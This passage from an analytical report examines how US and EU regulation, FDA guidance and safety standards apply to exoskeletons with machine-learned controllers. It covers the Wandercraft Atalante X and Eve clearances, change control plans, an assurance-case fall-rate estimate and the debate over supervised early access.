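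| Training | A programme that teaches clinician, user and companion to recognise safe environments | How they would recognise a movement the controller never learned |
| Labelling | The population for which evidence exists, with adverse events and test conditions | Whose data trained the controller |

Clinical testing has to match the device's intended use, so a maker can reduce the testing required by narrowing that use. If the label excludes stairs, the maker doesn't have to test the device on them, although a wearer may still encounter them.

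FDA (2015) republished the rule in May under its current name, which covers only leg exoskeletons. The rule does not cover powered prostheses because they replace a limb. A separate US rule places prosthetic limb components in class I, which generally requires no review before sale. A powered knee can therefore face less scrutiny than a much weaker exoskeleton, even though the knee's user may depend on it at every step.

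### What one clearance rested on

FDA (2025) cleared a version of Atalante X, Wandercraft's exoskeleton for clinics, for people with multiple sclerosis and for people with spinal cord injuries as high as the neck. The predicate, the device used for comparison, was an earlier version. To support use in the new groups, Wandercraft submitted Previnaire and colleagues' records of 33 patients, a trial of 14 people with multiple sclerosis and interim results from four more.

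Wandercraft also supplied data from more than 978 patients who had completed at least three sessions. That is a large number for this field, but the three-session minimum could exclude patients who were injured early. It would have excluded the participant in Gagnon and colleagues' study who broke both heel bones after one session. Wandercraft prepared its summary in March 2025, a month before it began recalling Atalante X over the risk of sideways falls.

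The summary also compares how two devices handle a loss of power. The EksoNR, another clinic exoskeleton, locks its knees and lets its hips move freely. Atalante X relies on a separate safety system that catches the patient. A clinic can install such a system, but a home user would need another form of fall protection.

### Guidance on AI and planned changes

The special controls date from a time when exoskeletons followed preset paths. The FDA has since written nonbinding guidance on AI in medical devices that shows makers what reviewers expect. The draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025) recommends describing the training and test data, reporting performance for relevant subgroups and planning how to monitor the device after sale. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots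 next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

Makers must normally file a new 510(k) for any software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative that Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker submits a plan for specific future changes along with the device, and the FDA reviews both. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), writing for a law firm, explain that the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

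A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists what will change, the modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop and test each change, and the impact assessment weighs benefits and risks. The FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from patient to patient, and suggests that makers define "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic ones. None of the FDA's six worked examples is a wearable robot. The closest is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a health worker then enters by hand, whereas an exoskeleton that adapts on the body applies updates to its motor control without anyone reviewing them first.

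In the simpler case, a maker retrains its network on data from more stroke survivors and sends the new version to every device. Under the guidance, it should test the new version on people whose data it did not use for training, generally from several sites, and compare it with both the original and the latest version. Because the software drives motors, the maker should also test its effect on the hardware. Such a test could have revealed that Scherpereel's simulated-only network would be unstable on a wearer, which could not be seen from its errors on recordings. If the new version misses a target set in advance, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

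A plan generally has to stay within the uses the FDA has already cleared. If a device is already cleared for stroke, for example, its maker could use a plan to improve the controller for a poorly served subgroup of stroke survivors. Extending a device's use from spinal cord injury to stroke would normally need a new application.

### A plan for a controller that adapts on the body

If an ankle exoskeleton adjusts the timing of its push to each wearer, the maker's description might allow the push to come up to 3 per cent of a stride earlier or later than the cleared setting, and only on level ground.

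That range may be too wide for delays. By the earlier calculation from Peng and colleagues' experiment, a delay of 3 per cent would lower the toe by about 2.4 cm, more than its usual clearance, while a delay of 1 per cent would lower it by about 0.8 cm. The maker might therefore allow torque to arrive up to 3 per cent early but only 1 per cent late, after checking that early torque causes no trouble while the foot still carries weight.

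The protocol also has to account for controller changes that nobody can test in advance for each wearer. If only one setting can change, and only within fixed limits, the maker can test both ends of the range on people from every intended group, including while they trip in a safety harness. The maker also needs to test the updating process with bad data, for example by delaying the heel sensor's signal by 50 milliseconds at every landing and confirming that the timing stops at its limit.

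The FDA also asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. An exoskeleton could go back to the cleared timing whenever the wearer puts it on, because the straps may sit differently each time. It could do the same if two independent sensors disagree about when the heel landed. Resetting would require a minute or two of relearning but would remove any error that had built up the day before.

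In the impact assessment, the maker has to consider changes in combination. If the plan lets the push come later and also lets the peak torque rise by 20 per cent, the latest allowed timing may no longer be safe, because a stronger late push can turn the foot further. The maker would have to test the latest timing together with the highest torque.

Telling users about changes is harder. Release notes work for an annual update but not for a setting that changes every few strides. A display showing the clinician how far the controller has moved from its cleared setting would be more useful, particularly if a wearer has spent weeks at the limit.

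A maker might argue that bounded timing adjustment is an ordinary function of the cleared device and needs no change control plan, because the network stays the same. The adjustment would need much the same tests either way.

### European law

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to evaluate clinical evidence for a medical exoskeleton and to keep collecting it after sale. An independent organisation called a notified body checks the makers' work, except for most devices in the lowest-risk class. The regulation also requires that software perform repeatably and reliably, and that makers reduce the risk from any single fault. The single-fault requirement clearly applies to a broken sensor, but it is less clear how it applies when a network runs as designed and gives an unusual wearer the wrong torque, because no part has failed.

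The AI Act adds duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. These makers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and use data that represent the intended users well enough. The data requirement is directly relevant to a controller for stroke survivors that was trained only on data from students. If a system keeps learning after sale, its maker must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, as can happen when a controller produces its own training labels. Changes that the maker specified in advance don't require a new assessment, much as under a US change control plan.

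Human oversight requirements are hard to apply to an exoskeleton because a wearer or therapist can decide when to use it and can switch it off, but neither can review a torque command before it reaches the leg.

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed applying the duties to medical devices through medical device law instead of directly through the Act. Under either date, makers could sell devices in 2026 without meeting these duties.

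Exoskeletons with no medical purpose fall under machinery law. On 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive. It requires an outside assessment when a component with machine-learned, "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function. A fall detector that keeps learning would probably need this assessment, but a network that the maker freezes before sale might not. Self-evolving control must also keep a machine within its defined task and range of movement. An exoskeleton can meet both conditions and still trip the wearer by pushing too late at the ankle.

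### Three safety standards

Makers commonly use technical standards to show that they meet these laws. ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, describes risk management for medical devices. The maker lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and reduces the risk, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort by warning the user. The process continues after sale. Its accompanying guidance splits the probability of harm into two parts:

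P = P₁ · P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then causes harm. For a late ankle push, a maker can measure P₁ by counting late pushes on test wearers. No one has measured P₂, the chance that a late push injures someone, for a learned controller. When a maker cannot estimate a probability, the guidance suggests judging the risk by severity alone, which would make even a rare fall a serious risk.

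ISO 14971 leaves each manufacturer to set its own limits for acceptable risk, and it has no specific method for learned software. For such software, the FDA refers manufacturers to AAMI CR 34971, a 2022 report on applying the standard to machine learning.

IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical robots that work physically with patients to restore, assess or support movement. It dates from 2019, with an amendment in 2024, and adds to the general rules for medical electrical equipment. It applies to exoskeletons but not prosthetic limbs. The standard addresses hazards such as unintended movement, but it does not specify how to validate a learned controller or how much a new wearer may differ from the people in the tests. Wandercraft's public summary for its Atalante X exoskeleton lists tests for electrical safety, software and skin compatibility, but does not list this standard.

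ISO 13482 applies to personal-care robots that are not medical devices. Its 2014 edition includes wearable devices among "physical assistant robots", and a draft successor widens the scope to service robots in general. The 2014 edition lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, which is closer to the problem of a learned controller than anything in the US exoskeleton rule. But the 2014 ISO standard does not specify how many people must try the device or how varied they should be.

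### Eve and a hiking exoskeleton

*510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), FDA's record for Eve, shows that FDA received Wandercraft's application on 5 February 2026 and cleared the device on 3 August under the number K260381. The record lists three clinical trials and no authorised change control plan, so Wandercraft would need a new 510(k) for any significant change to the way Eve walks.

The trials were small. MedPath's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI (site 2)* describes a study with no comparison group that lasted three to four weeks at two research centres and needed 24 people to complete it. TrialX's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI (WINY)* describes a similar study at one site, with up to 12 users and their companions. If the two research centres account for the other two registrations, as the titles suggest, the trials planned for about 36 users. Even if none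 of them fell, the share of similar users who would fall in such a trial could still be as high as about 8 per cent.

According to TrialX, researchers excluded companions from the Eve trial if they were not strong enough to hold the device when it lost balance. Eve's safety at home therefore depends partly on another person, and a companion who was strong enough during the trial may later be tired, distracted or weaker with age.

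The Robot Report states that one trial recruited people with injuries at or above the sixth thoracic vertebra, in the upper back. Exoskeleton Report's *FDA Clearance for Eve, Wandercraft’s Personal Use Self-Balancing Walking Exoskeleton* (2026) reports that eligible users may have injuries at any level. People with lower injuries usually control their trunk better, so extending the evidence to them is reasonable. However, they can also move in ways that the trial participants could not, and the device has to handle those movements.

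It is unclear how much of Eve's controller is learned. NVIDIA's *Wandercraft Begins Clinical Trials for Physical AI-Powered Personal Exoskeleton* describes AI training and simulation systems that Wandercraft planned to use, but the FDA's entry does not mention the control method.

Hypershell, a Shenzhen company, sells motorised hip exoskeletons directly to hikers and advertises software that recognises the wearer's activity and adjusts the assistance. These exoskeletons are much more like the systems studied in research on user-independent assistance than Eve is, because their wearers can walk unaided and no professional tunes the device.

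| | Eve | Hypershell's hip exoskeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Walking after spinal cord injury | Hiking and other recreation |
| Dependence on motors | Full support | Partial assistance |
| US review before sale | 510(k) | None |
| Clinical testing | Required | Not required |
| Access | Prescription | Open purchase |
| Second person | Trained companion | None |
| Public record | Database entry and trial registrations | Nothing comparable |

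In the United States, a hiking exoskeleton is an ordinary consumer product, and no agency approves it before it is sold. The maker must report dangerous defects, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall. In Europe, the maker assesses the risks, keeps a technical file that it does not have to publish, and usually declares for itself that the product complies.

This lighter treatment is defensible for healthy adults, because a strong walker can overpower a weak motor. But the device's legal treatment depends on the purpose its maker states, and some buyers will be older people with weakened legs, who are also the most likely to want it. European makers have to consider foreseeable misuse, so they ought to test the device on such wearers even if the advertising shows only fit hikers.

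### An assurance case for a user-independent controller

An assurance case sets out a safety claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. For a partial-assistance exoskeleton, the main claim might be that adults in a specified group can use it in specified places, without calibration, and suffer fewer than a set number of serious injuries per thousand hours of use. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

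| Claim | Argument | Evidence needed | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wearers resemble those tested | The test group covers the intended range of bodies and gaits | Results for each wearer, by age and impairment | Patients, and results for the worst-served wearer |
| The torque is usually suitable | Errors stay small for people outside the training data | Tests with the motors on | Direction and duration of errors |
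| The device recognises unsuitable situations | A detector withdraws help in time | Miss rates outdoors, for intended users | Cases where familiar readings need a different torque |
| Withdrawing help is safe | The wearer can continue without it | Sudden cut-offs on slopes and stairs | Tests on people with weak legs |
| A remaining wrong torque rarely causes a fall | Limits keep it within what the wearer can resist | Deliberate errors in a harness | Almost all data on patients |
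| The device stays safe in use | Monitoring catches new problems | Logged hours, falls and near-falls | Hours of use |

Laying out the argument this way shows how much one weak step can matter. Suppose that a wearer takes 3,000 steps an hour, the torque is wrong on one step in 1,000, the detector misses 15 per cent of the errors, and one missed error in 10,000 causes a fall. The fall rate is

3,000 × 0.001 × 0.15 × 0.0001 = 0.000045 per hour

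or about once in 110 years for someone who walks 200 hours a year. The figures are invented, and multiplying them in this way assumes that the detector is as likely to notice one error as another. If the errors come from a slipped sensor that also feeds the detector, it may miss all of them. The wearer would then fall about once in 17 years. A weaker wearer who falls after one error in 1,000 would do so nearly every other year.

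Researchers most often report the controller's accuracy, but that is only one factor in the risk of harm. A manufacturer that can't measure how likely a wrong torque is to cause a fall may do better to lower the torque limit than to improve the network.

### Proof before sale or supervised early access

People who favour stricter proof can point to how few reports reach the FDA after sale and to the follow-up studies that ReWalk failed to carry out. A maker can also base a clearance on its own previous device, as Wandercraft did for Atalante X, so thin evidence for the first device may carry over to later ones. And without the professional check that came with personal calibration, a wearer may first discover that the controller works badly for them while alone on a staircase.

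The argument for earlier access is that testing cannot find every problem in advance. Trials of a few dozen people will miss rare gaits, and a trial large enough to measure falls directly would take years, while people who could have walked would have to wait. Waiting also carries risk, since most of the fractures in the veterans' trial happened outside the exoskeleton.

Much of the disagreement is about how many people would get hurt before monitoring revealed a fault. Suppose that 500 people each use a device for 1.5 hours a week, and a faulty update causes one fall in every 500 hours of use, or 1.5 falls a week. If users report one fall in ten and the maker investigates after three reports, the investigation will start after about 20 weeks and 30 falls. If the device automatically reports every fall to the maker, it will start after two weeks and three falls.

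Supervised early access is much easier to defend when the device records falls, hours of use and each withdrawal of assistance, and somebody outside the company can see the data. For a partial-assistance device with weak motors, regulators could reasonably accept a modest trial followed by supervised use, then widen access as fall-free hours accumulate. A full-support device needs stronger proof of safety first, at least for loss of power and loss of balance, because each fall could break a hip. Consumer devices currently face neither strict proof requirements nor close monitoring. Automatic logging would be an inexpensive first step, if buyers agree to share the data.
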